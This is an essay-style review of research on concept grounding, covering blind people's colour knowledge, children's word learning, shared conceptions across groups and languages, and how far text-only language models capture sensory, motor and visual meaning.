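Later work distinguishes knowing what colour particular things are from understanding how colour works. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2021 study in which every sighted participant, but only about half of the blind ones, said that carrots are orange. Yet both groups expected two pieces of paper to match in colour more often than two cars. According to The Brighter Side's news report on this research, *Blind people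 can’t see color but understand it the same way*, participants were also asked about objects they could not have heard of before, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and the two groups agreed on how likely another such object was to be the same colour. Participants could not have memorised those answers, so blind people seem to have a general understanding of why things have the colours they do, even when they are unsure what colour a particular thing is.

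### Similar brains, with some differences

Similar answers could come from different mental representations, so researchers have also studied the brain. Hauptman and colleagues scanned 21 people who were blind from birth and 22 sighted people while they listened to pairs of words and rated how close the meanings were. The words included nouns for animals and places, and verbs such as "sparkle" and "glow", which describe light that people can perceive directly only by sight.

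The average ratings of blind and sighted participants correlated 0.85 for verbs describing light, about the same as for verbs of sound and of hand and mouth actions (0.88). If missing a sense damages the concepts that depend on it, the correlation should have been lowest for the verbs describing light. The correlation was lower for animals (0.70) than for places (0.86). The researchers excluded one blind participant whose ratings were far from the rest of the group's, which may make the blind group look slightly more uniform than it was.

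These results make sense given what sight would add in each case. People distinguish verbs for light largely by how intense the light is and whether it comes and goes. A flash is strong and brief or repeated, while a glow is weak and steady. Sounds vary in the same ways, so a blind person could understand much of the difference by analogy with hearing. Telling a sparrow from a finch depends more on small details of appearance, which a blind person can't learn from hearing the birds or from knowing that both are birds.

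The scans mostly matched the ratings. In both groups, a region in the left temporal lobe that responds more to verbs than to nouns responded to light verbs, and its patterns of activity distinguished them from hand verbs. Researchers had earlier explained this region's response to action verbs as the result of stored information about visual motion, but people without that information show the response too. A region that responds more to animals than to places was also in a similar position in both groups, although patterns of activity separated animals from places more clearly in sighted people.

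Blindness alters the brain considerably. The review *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* reports that parts of the visual system take on work in language and other high-level thinking. This is a reason to doubt that the brain's layout for concepts is simply fixed at birth and unalterable by experience. Still, the review concludes that blindness changes sensory representations a great deal and conceptual ones only modestly.

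Wang and colleagues (2020) found that the brain stores knowledge of object colours in two forms. An area near the front of the left temporal lobe held this knowledge in both blind and sighted people, while visual areas held it only in sighted people. This partly supports both sides of the earlier dispute. Sighted people seem to store some of their colour knowledge in a visual form, as Barsalou would expect, but they also have a form of it that does not come from seeing. The experiment does not show which form they rely on when they understand the word "banana".

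Newer studies examine what takes the place of sight in blind people's concepts. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people used silent gestures to convey the meanings of words. Blind people gestured relatively less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but just as often for objects that people do handle. In a separate task, they listed fewer perceptual features for animals. For "banana", people in both groups might mime peeling one, but sighted people were more likely to then mime eating it or trace its outline. The two groups shared much of their knowledge and differed mostly in the details that come from their own senses and actions.

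### Which claim survives

A blind person who says that elephants have fur has a concept of the right thing but a mistaken belief about it, like the child who thinks that apples grow underground. Differences in what blind and sighted people associate with a word do not amount to different concepts either, unless we say the same about differences among sighted people, who vary quite a lot. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes research in which a sample of 100 people had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin", and each person assumed that others shared their own.

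The evidence supports the modest claim that perception shapes people's conceptions, particularly of how living things look, and affects which similarities they notice. The claim that someone must have seen elephants, or anything at all, to have the concept ELEPHANT is very hard to defend. RED is more contentious, because some philosophers think there is a "phenomenal" concept of how red looks. On their view, Mary, the colour scientist in a famous thought experiment, lacks this concept until she first sees red. Even if they are right, blind people can still think and reason about red things, and be wrong about them.

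Much of Barsalou's theory can accommodate this. He expects people with different perceptual systems to represent the same concept somewhat differently, and a blind person's simulator for dogs would include the sound of barking, the feel of fur and the pull of a lead. But he would have to give up the idea that grasping a concept adequately means re-enacting what most people experience. It also remains unsettled whether re-enactment constitutes understanding or only accompanies it, since someone who re-enacts a bark might also have an amodal representation of dogs.

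Blind people still hear, touch, move and feel hungry, and they learned words such as "round", "heavy" and "loud" along with experiences of round, heavy and loud things. This is consistent with Harnad's proposal, because someone could build ELEPHANT out of such words without ever seeing an elephant. Xie and Alanwar compare a text-trained model to a person born blind, who also learns what animals look like from language and does worst on colour. The comparison is fair for colour but much less so for shape and weight, which the blind person has felt and the model has not. Even Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, learned her first words from a teacher who spelled them into her hand.

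## What language and other people contribute to human concepts

Helen Keller could feel the letters spelled into her palm, but she still had to work out what they were for. Children who can see and hear face an easier version of this task. When a parent says a new word in a room full of things, the child has to guess which one it names. Joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so, narrows the possibilities.

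### Following a speaker's eyes

*Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference* (Baldwin, 1993) tested whether infants use a speaker's gaze to decide what a new word refers to. Forty-eight infants between 14 and 19 months old heard made-up names, such as "peri", for unfamiliar toys. Sometimes the experimenter looked at and named the toy the infant was already looking at, and sometimes a different one. In the second case, an infant who simply connects a new word with whatever the infant is looking at would attach "peri" to the wrong toy.

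Later, the experimenter asked half the infants "Where's the peri?" and the other half for the one they liked, to check that right answers didn't just reflect a favourite toy. Only the oldest infants, at 18 to 19 months, picked the right toy when the experimenter had named one they were not looking at. The youngest, at 14 to 15 months, did not reliably learn a name even when they and the experimenter had been looking at the same toy.

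The speaker's presence also seems to matter. *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition* describes an experiment in which children heard a new word either from an adult who was looking at the toy with them or from a hidden adult who they thought was on the phone. They seemed to learn the word only from the adult who was looking at the toy.

Many psychologists conclude that toddlers work out what a speaker intends to name. Samuelson, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Grounding Word Learning in Space*, offer a simpler explanation, that toddlers link a word to a toy through the toy's usual location. They repeated a task of Baldwin's in which children first played with two toys, each on its own side of a table. The experimenter then hid the toys in two buckets, looked into one and said "Modi!" When asked for the modi afterwards, children of 16 to 18 months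 chose the right toy 73% of the time. If the toys had swapped sides during play, they chose it only 48% of the time, no better than chance, although the experimenter looked into the bucket just as clearly. With other children, the experimenter used no buckets and instead held a hand out to one side, snapped her fingers and said the word. These children chose the toy that belonged on that side 67% of the time.

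These children may have connected the word with the toy they remembered in that place, without thinking about what the experimenter meant. This weakens the case for mind-reading in very young children, although most of these children were younger than the infants who succeeded in Baldwin's gaze experiment. Either way, the adult directs the child's attention to the right place at the right moment.

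Joint attention gives the child a first guess at what a word means, which later conversations can improve, though it does not solve Quine's problem of the rabbit and its parts. Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions*, describe a child who hears "bear-gone" as a stuffed bear disappears, and later hears "ball-gone" as a ball does. By comparing the two, the child can work out what "bear", "ball" and "gone" each contribute. Guesses can also go wrong. A Flemish two-year-old heard adults say "goed weekend" ("enjoy your weekend") as they left the day-care centre, and began saying it at home before going to fetch a toy from the next room. The toddler had understood that the phrase was a farewell, but not that it was about Saturday and Sunday. On Beuls and Van Eecke's account, children keep the guesses that help them communicate and gradually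 drop the others.

### Words that come before their meanings

Nobody can point to the number seven the way they can point to a bear. Rane and colleagues briefly mention "Quinian bootstrapping", the developmental psychologist Susan Carey's theory of how children learn such concepts. On this theory, a child first learns a word as a placeholder, with little or no meaning, and fills in the meaning later. Number words are Carey's main example in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009).

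Many two-year-olds can recite the numbers up to ten, but if you ask them for three toys, they grab a handful. They know the list much as they know a nursery rhyme. Over the next year or so, they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three", often with months in between. Then, usually between the ages of three and four, they start to count out five or seven toys correctly, without having learned those words one at a time.

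Carey explains the jump as an analogy. Infants can keep track of three or four separate objects and roughly compare larger quantities, but neither ability gives them the idea of *exactly* seven. Children also learn a list of number words in a fixed order, by rote, from other people. Once they know what the first few words mean, they can notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the collection. If they extend this to the rest of the list, "seven" means one more than six. The order of the words thus provides a structure that perception did not. In the terms used here, the concept depends largely on linguistic grounding, though that grounding relies on a few words the child has already connected with small collections of things.

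Some of the best evidence that having a list of number words matters comes from deaf adults in Nicaragua who never learned a sign language and communicate with their own gestures. Spaepen and colleagues reported in 2011 that these adults had jobs and handled money, yet often failed to match the number of objects in a collection exactly when there were more than three. They had sight and touch, lived among people who count, and had practical reasons to count, but they had no list of number words. The study included only four such adults, so it cannot show how general the failure is.

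Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield objected in 2006 that the analogy leads to the ordinary numbers only if the child already assumes a good deal about them. Everything a child has observed about collections of one, two and three things also fits a system in which the numbers eventually start again, as they do after twelve on a clock face. Something else must therefore lead the child to the ordinary system. Defenders of Carey reply that limited evidence never rules out every strange hypothesis, and that people learn anyway. The reply seems fair, but it means that the analogy cannot be the whole explanation, because the child must also tend to generalise in the normal way.

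Timing is a further difficulty. Davidson, Eng and Barner found in 2012 that many children who could count out any number of toys on request could not say whether adding one toy to a box of five made six or seven. If the jump in counting comes before children understand that each word means one more than the last, that understanding can't cause the jump. The result is still consistent with the idea of a placeholder, and may even support it, because "seven" would still lack part of its meaning for a child who already uses it correctly.

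### How two adults settle on a meaning

Adults also adjust what they mean to suit each other. In 1996 Brennan and Clark asked pairs of people to put picture cards in the same order without seeing each other's cards. One person, the director, described each card so that the other could find it. "Shoe" was enough if the set contained only one shoe, but if it contained several, the director had to say something like "pennyloafer". When the pair returned to a set with a single shoe, directors often kept saying "pennyloafer", even though "shoe" would have been enough.

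Brennan and Clark called this a "conceptual pact", a temporary agreement between two people about how to think of an object. Directors who got a new partner were more likely to go back to "shoe", so the longer name was not simply a habit. The names pairs settle on can also become very short. Xie and Alanwar cite an experiment with abstract figures in which "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" became "the ice skater" after a few rounds. In similar experiments with drawings, partners who gave each other feedback ended up with marks so simple that outsiders could not read them.

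In 2004, Pickering and Garrod proposed a more automatic process called interactive alignment. Hearing a word or a sentence structure makes us more likely to use it ourselves. If you call something a "couch", I will probably call it a couch too, even if I usually say "sofa". On their account, using more similar words and grammar helps two speakers picture the situation they are discussing in more similar ways, mostly without either considering what the other knows. Automatic copying alone doesn't easily explain why Brennan and Clark's directors changed their wording for a new partner, but it could explain much of the agreement between partners who stay together.

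It is less clear how much any of this changes people's concepts. Two people can agree to call a figure "the ice skater" without either of them changing their concept of ice skaters. Rane and colleagues treat how strongly two speakers affect each other as a promising measure of concept alignment. This measure rises in friendly conversations and falls in arguments, but in either case the speakers may or may not mean the same thing by a word like "freedom".

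### Why large groups end up with similar categories

Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, found that large groups name things more predictably than pairs do, even though their members introduce many more names. They made a series of 1,500 unfamiliar shapes that changed gradually from one to the next, with no natural boundaries. In each round of an online game, two players saw the same three shapes. One player typed a label of up to six characters for one of the shapes, and the other guessed which shape it was for. A correct guess earned both players money. Some people played at least 100 rounds with the same partner, while others changed partners within a group of 6, 8, 24 or 50.

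Different pairs shared only 6% of their labels. Different groups of 50 shared 50%, and they divided the series of shapes at similar places even though they had no contact with each other. Extra rounds made each pair more settled in its own system but did not bring the pairs closer together.

The explanation is partly statistical. A few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people independently, while most occurred to hardly anyone. In a pair, a rare label can win by luck. In a group of 50, several people are likely to suggest "crab", so players meet it repeatedly and start using it. To check whether "crab" won just because it was the best description, the researchers placed helpers in six groups of 24, making up 37% of the players, and told them to use the rare label "sumo". "Sumo" beat "crab" in all six groups.

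A community can therefore arrive at a category that most of its members did not start with, and another community may well arrive at the same one. Shared experience may still matter. All the players lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language, which is probably part of why so many of them thought of crabs and bunnies. Groups with other first languages might have converged on different categories.

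### Abstract words

The shapes in this game were visible, but instances of freedom or justice have no common appearance, so a child cannot learn these words by comparing the things that adults look at when they say them. The psychologist Anna Borghi and her colleagues argue that we therefore depend more on other people and on language for abstract concepts than for concrete ones. Their theory, called "words as social tools", applies to using concepts as well as learning them. When an abstract word is hard to understand, we may explain it to ourselves in inner speech or get ready to ask someone who knows more.

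In 2021, Fini and colleagues tested whether people rely on others more when a concept is abstract. Participants guessed which concept went with a picture and could ask a partner for hints. They asked for more hints when the concept was abstract. However, a control study confirmed that abstract concepts were also harder to match with pictures, and people may ask for more help with anything difficult.

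In another experiment, Fini and colleagues had people classify words as abstract or concrete by pressing pedals. Repeating a syllable aloud, which interferes with inner speech, slowed their decisions about abstract words more than those about concrete words. This is decent evidence that inner speech helps adults process abstract words, but it provides little evidence about whether they learned those words from other people. The claim that they did is more important for comparing humans with machines, and it is plausible mainly because it is hard to see how else a child could learn what "justice" means.

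Abstract words can depend on language and still require experience. Beuls and Van Eecke argue that conversations about democracy and eternity would be hollow without experience of things such as authority, permanence and boredom. A child whose older sister always chooses the game knows something about unequal power well before learning the word "democracy". If Beuls and Van Eecke are right, a camera would supply rather little of the experience that abstract words need.

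### How many concepts of a penguin?

The evidence so far explains how people could come to share concepts, but it doesn't show that they do, as the "apple" argument assumes. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count the different versions of a concept in a population. They recruited 1,799 Americans online and assigned each one an animal or a politician. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. Participants answered each question twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

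A program then sorted the people who had judged the same word into clusters with similar answers. It added a cluster only if people differed from each other by more than their own inconsistency would explain. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 clusters for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians.

A sample will miss rare versions, so the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest. If many species turn up only once in a survey, there are probably others that nobody has seen yet. In its basic form, with $S$ clusters among $n$ people, of which $f_1$ contain one person and $f_2$ contain two, the estimated total is

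$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Suppose 100 people fall into 8 clusters, 4 with one person each and 2 with two people each. The estimated number of clusters in the whole population is 8 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 12. Marti and colleagues used a refined version of this formula and concluded that people hold at least ten to thirty versions of a common noun's meaning.

Many of the versions are rare, so the chance that two people share one is more informative than the number of versions. That chance ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. For at least one animal, then, two people chosen at random are more likely than not to share a version.

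People also guessed how many others out of 100 would agree with each answer. They typically guessed about two-thirds, whether the true figure was 80% or close to zero, so even people whose answer almost nobody shared tended to think they were in the majority.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether various adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians. The number of clusters was similar. Nearly everybody agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful. The researchers point out that some of them may have disagreed about what "graceful" means rather than about seals.

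Marti and colleagues describe the clusters as different concepts, but "conceptions" is the better word. If every cluster were a separate concept, most people would be unable to agree or disagree with each other about penguins, which is hard to believe. The results refute the idea that similar bodies, senses and language give everyone the same conception, since these participants shared all three. They also suggest that feeling understood is a poor guide to how much two people agree.

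### Across languages and cultures

If the people around us shape our concepts, speakers of different languages should differ in predictable ways. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared words for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using embeddings trained mainly on each language's Wikipedia. For the English word "beautiful", their program finds the 100 closest words in the set, such as "colourful", "love" and "delicate". It then measures how close the French translations of those words are to "beau". "Colourful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "beautiful", while "multicolore" has only 0.22 to "beau". The program correlates the two sets of similarities, does the same starting from French, and averages the two correlations.

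Number words, words for time and common kinship terms agreed most closely, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, and "feather" and "branch" only 0.12. Two collections of English text scored just 0.53 on average when compared with each other, so 0.37 is fairly good but 0.12 is still poor. Concrete words did not agree better than abstract ones, which is surprising if we get the meanings of concrete words from a world that everyone perceives in much the same way. Number and kinship words belong to small systems with clear rules, so a word's place in the system largely determines its meaning. This fits Carey's idea that children learn "seven" from its position in a list.

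Languages agreed more when their speakers' cultures had more in common, as measured by 92 non-linguistic traits. This remained true after the researchers controlled for geography and the languages' shared history. However, the agreement scores describe patterns in text, not what people think, and they correlated only 0.33 with human ratings of how well 201 Dutch and English words translate each other.

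Newer work finds much more agreement. For *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked 253 speakers of eight languages to rate 207 concepts on 13 aspects, including colour, taste, time and emotion. About 66% of the variation in the ratings was common to all participants, and only about 4% was specific to a language. The rest presumably reflects individual differences and noise. Differences between languages followed climate more closely than culture, but eight languages are too few to separate the two with much confidence. Culture also mattered in one of the paper's analyses of text.

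I think the two sets of results are compatible, because they measure different things. People everywhere will give similar answers when asked whether roses have much to do with colour, but which words appear in the same contexts as "rose" depends on what a community writes about. The evidence on concrete words is harder to reconcile. Steimer (2023), in *Large-scale data study offers insight into cross-cultural thinking and communication*, reports on a study that found less variation between languages for concrete meanings than for abstract ones, contrary to Thompson and colleagues.

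### What to expect of a machine

As with word ratings, a fair test compares a machine with individual people. Its judgments should differ from a person's by no more than those of another member of the same community would. How much difference that allows depends on the word and the community. A system that places seven after nine is wrong, but many people would agree with one that rates seals as graceless. A system could also match English speakers' associations with "beautiful" well and French speakers' associations with "beau" poorly. Because people settle many meanings as they talk, a test that presents each question only once will miss part of what they can do. Separate evidence is needed to show whether models can also do this in conversation.

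Rane and colleagues want stronger proof of alignment from machines than from people, because we can assume more about how another person understands a word. This is reasonable even if the standard for alignment is the same for both. If you and I agree on ten questions about penguins, our similar bodies and upbringing give some reason to expect that we will agree on the eleventh. We have less reason to expect this of a machine, so we should ask it more questions, and more unusual ones.

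Variety among people also matters when a model stands in for a whole population, as in a simulated survey. Xie and Alanwar cite research in which no model showed as much conceptual diversity as a human population, and training models to behave as people want reduced their diversity further. A single conversation partner doesn't need that diversity, since each person also brings only one conception of a penguin to a conversation. But people overestimate how much they agree with each other, and they will probably do the same with a chatbot, so a user's impression that a chatbot uses a word in the same sense is weak evidence that it does.

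## How much text alone can teach a model

Children learn "red" while seeing red things, and adults correct them when they misuse the word. A text-only model has only linguistic grounding, so it learns "red" from the words people write near it. The linguist J. R. Firth argued in 1957 that a word's meaning limits which words occur around it. If he was right, a learner could infer something about a word's meaning from the words around it.

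### Learning from neighbouring words

Suppose we count how often three colour words appear within a few words of "fire", "sunset", "sea" and "paint". These counts are invented.

| | fire | sunset | sea | paint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| orange | 5 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| blue | 1 | 2 | 9 | 5 |

Each row is a very simple embedding. A common way to compare two embeddings is the cosine, which for counts like these is 1 if the numbers are in the same proportions and 0 if the words share no neighbours:

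$$\cos(\text{red, orange}) = \frac{8\times5+6\times7+1\times1+5\times4}{\sqrt{126}\times\sqrt{91}} \approx 0.96$$

For "red" and "blue" the similarity is only 0.46. The counts put red nearer to orange than to blue, as human vision does. Nothing in the table records a colour, but people have seen red and orange fires and sunsets and written about them.

Real text works in much the same way. *Distributional Semantics* (Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2024) reviews research from the 1990s in which Nick Chater and his colleagues counted which words appeared near each of 1,000 common words in 2.1 million words of speech to children. The counts were enough to separate nouns from verbs, and in places to group words by meaning, as in a group of foods that also included "playdough".

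Later programs predict a word's neighbours instead of counting them. Word2vec (2013) starts with a list of random numbers for each word and repeatedly adjusts the lists to make better predictions. Because "red" and "orange" have similar neighbours, training gives them similar lists. Large language models predict the next word from everything before it. Their numbers for a word also depend on its context, so "orange" gets different numbers in a recipe and in a paint catalogue.

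By 2021 researchers had shown that some of this structure matches perception. Abdou and colleagues compared text-only models' embeddings of colour words with a standard colour map, where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people, and found a clear correspondence. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick gave text-only models a few examples that paired direction words with positions in a grid, or colour words with numerical colour codes. The largest model could often then use related words correctly without an example, such as "right" after examples of "left". Most words, however, don't belong to domains as small and orderly as colour and direction.

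### Ratings for the senses and the body

Xu and colleagues tested a much wider range of words. They had four models rate about 4,442 words that appear in both the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, and compared the models' ratings with people's. The seven Glasgow scales they used, such as valence and arousal, do not specifically measure anything about the senses or the body, unlike the eleven Lancaster scales.

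The table shows on how many scales each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other.

| Model | Learned from | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the four models matched people in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the action scales. A match means only that the researchers found no good evidence that the model did worse than a person. Even by this lenient standard, neither text-only model matched people on any sensory or action scale. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were.

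The decline from senses to actions is less regular than it appears from the totals. Xu and colleagues also ran a representational similarity analysis on the combined scales in each group. The two OpenAI models' correlations with people were about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor scales, but about 0.21 lower for actions. The two Google models' correlations were more than 0.2 lower for both. Weaker agreement on actions therefore held for both companies' models, while agreement on the senses depended a good deal on the model.

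Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why actions are so hard. People may seldom describe them in detail, since every reader knows that we kick with our feet, or knowledge of action may depend more on having a body. A smaller problem with the test is that human raters saw pictures of the body parts, while the models got descriptions in words. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), which makes a similar comparison, leaves out the body-part scales because most of its models cannot take pictures as input.

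The study also offers evidence that images help. People's ratings for sight had a correlation of 0.69 with their ratings for imageability (how easily people can imagine the thing), but only 0.01 with their ratings for taste. GPT-4 tended to improve most over GPT-3.5 on the scales that correlated most strongly with sight. The strength of that correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

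This is suggestive, but the models trained with and without images differ in many other ways, and the companies have not published enough detail to separate the causes. GPT-4 also improved a great deal on taste, which pictures can hardly teach. GPT-3.5's agreement with individuals on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Gemini, which had learned from images, was still 1.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other on sight.

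The GPT ratings date from mid-2023, so they are weak evidence of how current models would do. Xu and colleagues checked one newer model, DeepSeek-V3, and found it comparable to GPT-4. They take this as support for their conclusion that language models still struggle with the finer sensory and motor features of words. But DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so if it does about as well as GPT-4, GPT-4's gains may not have come from images.

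### Sensory information that ratings can miss

A model may rate a word poorly even when it has the relevant information, because the question may fail to elicit it. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) looked for this information in word embeddings by training a small network to predict a word's eleven Lancaster ratings from its embedding. They then tested the network on words left out of the training. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average squared error was about 0.016, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average rating. The embeddings came from word2vec and two other systems, all much simpler than GPT-4, so even simple systems can capture a fair amount of sensory information.

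The errors were smallest for taste and smell, probably in part because most words have little to do with either, so a low guess is usually close.

Gupta and colleagues then asked 281 students which of several nonsense words best suited a given sense or part of the body, and compared the choices with their network's predictions. The two correlated for six of the eleven scales, most strongly for interoception (0.73) and hearing (0.69), but not for touch or smell. The network linked "crilollering" with hearing, perhaps because it looks a bit like "hollering".

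This method is limited because the network learned from human ratings how to extract the sensory information. That information may have little effect on which words the language model itself treats as similar.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025; a different Xu), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, measured similarity without that help. They gave a text-only model, LLaMA3-70B, example descriptions paired with the words they described, then a new description to complete, such as "Earth's natural satellite" for "moon". They used the model's internal numbers just before it produced the word as its representation of the concept. Given 24 examples, the model produced the exact word 89% of the time.

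These representations matched people's judgments well. The researchers used them to sort objects from the THINGS collection into the categories people use, with 91% accuracy, and to place things on scales, such as animals by speed. The placements correlated above 0.5 with human ratings on 48 of 52 scales.

On the odd-one-out task, the model was right 52.4% of the time, a bit more than halfway from guessing to the ceiling of 67.7%. It did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture, and colour was its weakest area, as it was for people born blind. Some of that gap may come from the test, because the people saw photographs while the model had only descriptions, which wouldn't include details such as the bright green of the mug in a particular photograph.

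The prompt also affects how closely a text-only model's representations match those of models trained on images or sounds. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave a text-only model, Qwen3-32B, the captions of 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia. They asked it to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described, let it write a short continuation, and averaged its internal activations over that text. They then compared these averages with the embeddings of a model trained only on images and another trained only on sounds. Asking it to "see" brought its representations closer to the image model's and further from the sound model's, and asking it to "hear" did the reverse.

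One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a dish of fried rice in an omelette. With no cue, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the captions it treated as most similar included ones about a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to "see", it described the rice, omelette and toppings, and the most similar captions were about other dishes.

Wang and colleagues tested whether any visual words would work as well by adding ten random ones to each caption, but this made the match with the image model worse. Removing the sensory words from the language model's continuations also made it worse, so the description had to be both sensory and right for the scene.

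The cue didn't help if the researchers took the model's numbers before it had written anything. The model seems able to work out what a dish looks like, but this seems to have little effect on its numbers until it has written out the details. Xu and colleagues asked only for ratings, so their models couldn't write out details first, and the results may understate what the models had learned. The practical benefit of the cue was small, though. In a test where a model answered yes-or-no questions about pictures using only captions, asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its overall score from 64.8 to 67.1.

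### Do text models and image models converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that these similarities are part of a wider trend. According to their "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", neural networks that learn from different kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". If so, it may matter little in the long run whether a model learns from text or images.

As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* explains, their theoretical argument treats the world as a series of events, each of which we can observe in several ways. Suppose every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. If two events $a$ and $b$ often occur together, their pictures will occur together just as often as their sentences do. Some common training methods make the similarity of two embeddings approximate the quantity

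$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

which is zero if $a$ and $b$ occur together only as often as chance would predict. If snow and skis turn up together four times as often as that, the value is log 4 for pictures and sentences alike. With unlimited data, an image model and a text model would therefore arrange everything in the same way.

Real pictures and sentences don't correspond in this way, because one picture can have many captions, and much writing, such as a story about dragons, doesn't record anything anyone observed. The hypothesis therefore depends on how similar actual models are.

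Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to an image model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and counted how many items were on both lists. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with far more pictures. With 1,024 to choose from, the overlap was 0.135, or between one and two items out of ten, compared with about a tenth of an item by chance. With 15 million, it fell to 0.008. Agreement between two models of the same kind persisted as the collection grew, so the measure itself did not cause the drop.

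In a small collection of captioned photographs, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so an image model and a language model will both find it. In a huge collection, the image model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues got stable agreement between the models only when they let each list of nearest matches grow with the collection, to 1% of its items. So the models share broad categories but organise things differently within them. Better language models had also tended to match image models more closely, but that trend levelled off with recent models.

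A separate criticism, made by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, is that many measures of similarity give higher scores to models with longer embeddings, even when the embeddings are unrelated. Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers also favours models with more layers. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the pictures and captions and measured how high the scores went by chance.

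After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the models' overall arrangements disappeared. Items still tended to have the same nearest neighbours across models, but the distances to those neighbours did not match in the same way. Koepke and colleagues reply that in a collection of about a thousand items, even the ten nearest neighbours are a coarse measure, so the remaining agreement may be the same overlap in broad categories. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that still showed convergence after the correction differ from the others in what they compare, as well as in scale, so the contrast between them can be interpreted in more than one way.

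This evidence shows that text is enough to learn some of the broad distinctions that an image model finds in pictures, such as the one between food and vehicles. A fruit grower, or even a five-year-old, knows much more than that about apples. The evidence also doesn't directly show whether models share human concepts, since two models could agree with each other but not with people.

### An agent that learned words by acting

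Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, extended the comparison to action. They trained a simulated agent to move around a small grid of coloured balls, boxes and keys and follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key". It learned by copying the moves of a program that could already carry out the instructions. Part of its visual system had earlier training on labelled photographs, but the agent started with no information about which words are alike, so whatever it learned about those similarities came from learning to act.

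The researchers then compared how the agent and several language models arranged all 108 possible instructions. For each instruction, they checked how many of its 15 nearest neighbours were the same in the agent and in each model. The agent shared 70% to 73% of them with three text-only models, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek (the paper's table of averages gives 68% to 70%). These three models shared 83% to 93% with each other. BERT, an older text-only model, shared only 35% with the agent, and random embeddings shared about 13%.

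The 70% figure is less impressive than it looks because the instructions are alike. They combine six verb phrases, three objects and six colours, so each instruction has the same colour as 17 others. Two systems that grouped the instructions by colour but agreed about nothing else would share 15/17, or 88%, of the 15 nearest neighbours, but only 1/17, or about 6%, of the single nearest neighbours. The agent and the three text-only models shared only 4% to 5% of the single nearest neighbours.

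A single crude grouping, by colour or by verb phrase, could therefore account for most of the agreement, and a text-only model could make such a grouping just from the words the instructions share. Milano and Nolfi acknowledge that their world and its vocabulary are very simple, and that a similar arrangement doesn't establish the same grounding or understanding. The experiment takes a good approach to the question, but it would need a much richer set of instructions to answer it.

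### Is text ungrounded?

A text-only model has no sensorimotor grounding, but people who do have it wrote most of the text it learns from. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* quotes an example from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Someone who describes a hiking trip is likely to use the words "mountain", "trail" and "camping" close together, because those things go together in our experience. So patterns in the world help cause patterns in text, through the people who write it.

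Contreras Kallens and Christiansen give a related explanation of how models without sensorimotor grounding can capture so much about meaning, a puzzle they call the "distributional paradox". They think languages have changed over many generations to suit human minds, leaving statistical patterns in usage that help people learn and communicate. A model that learns these patterns benefits indirectly from the perception and thought that shaped them.

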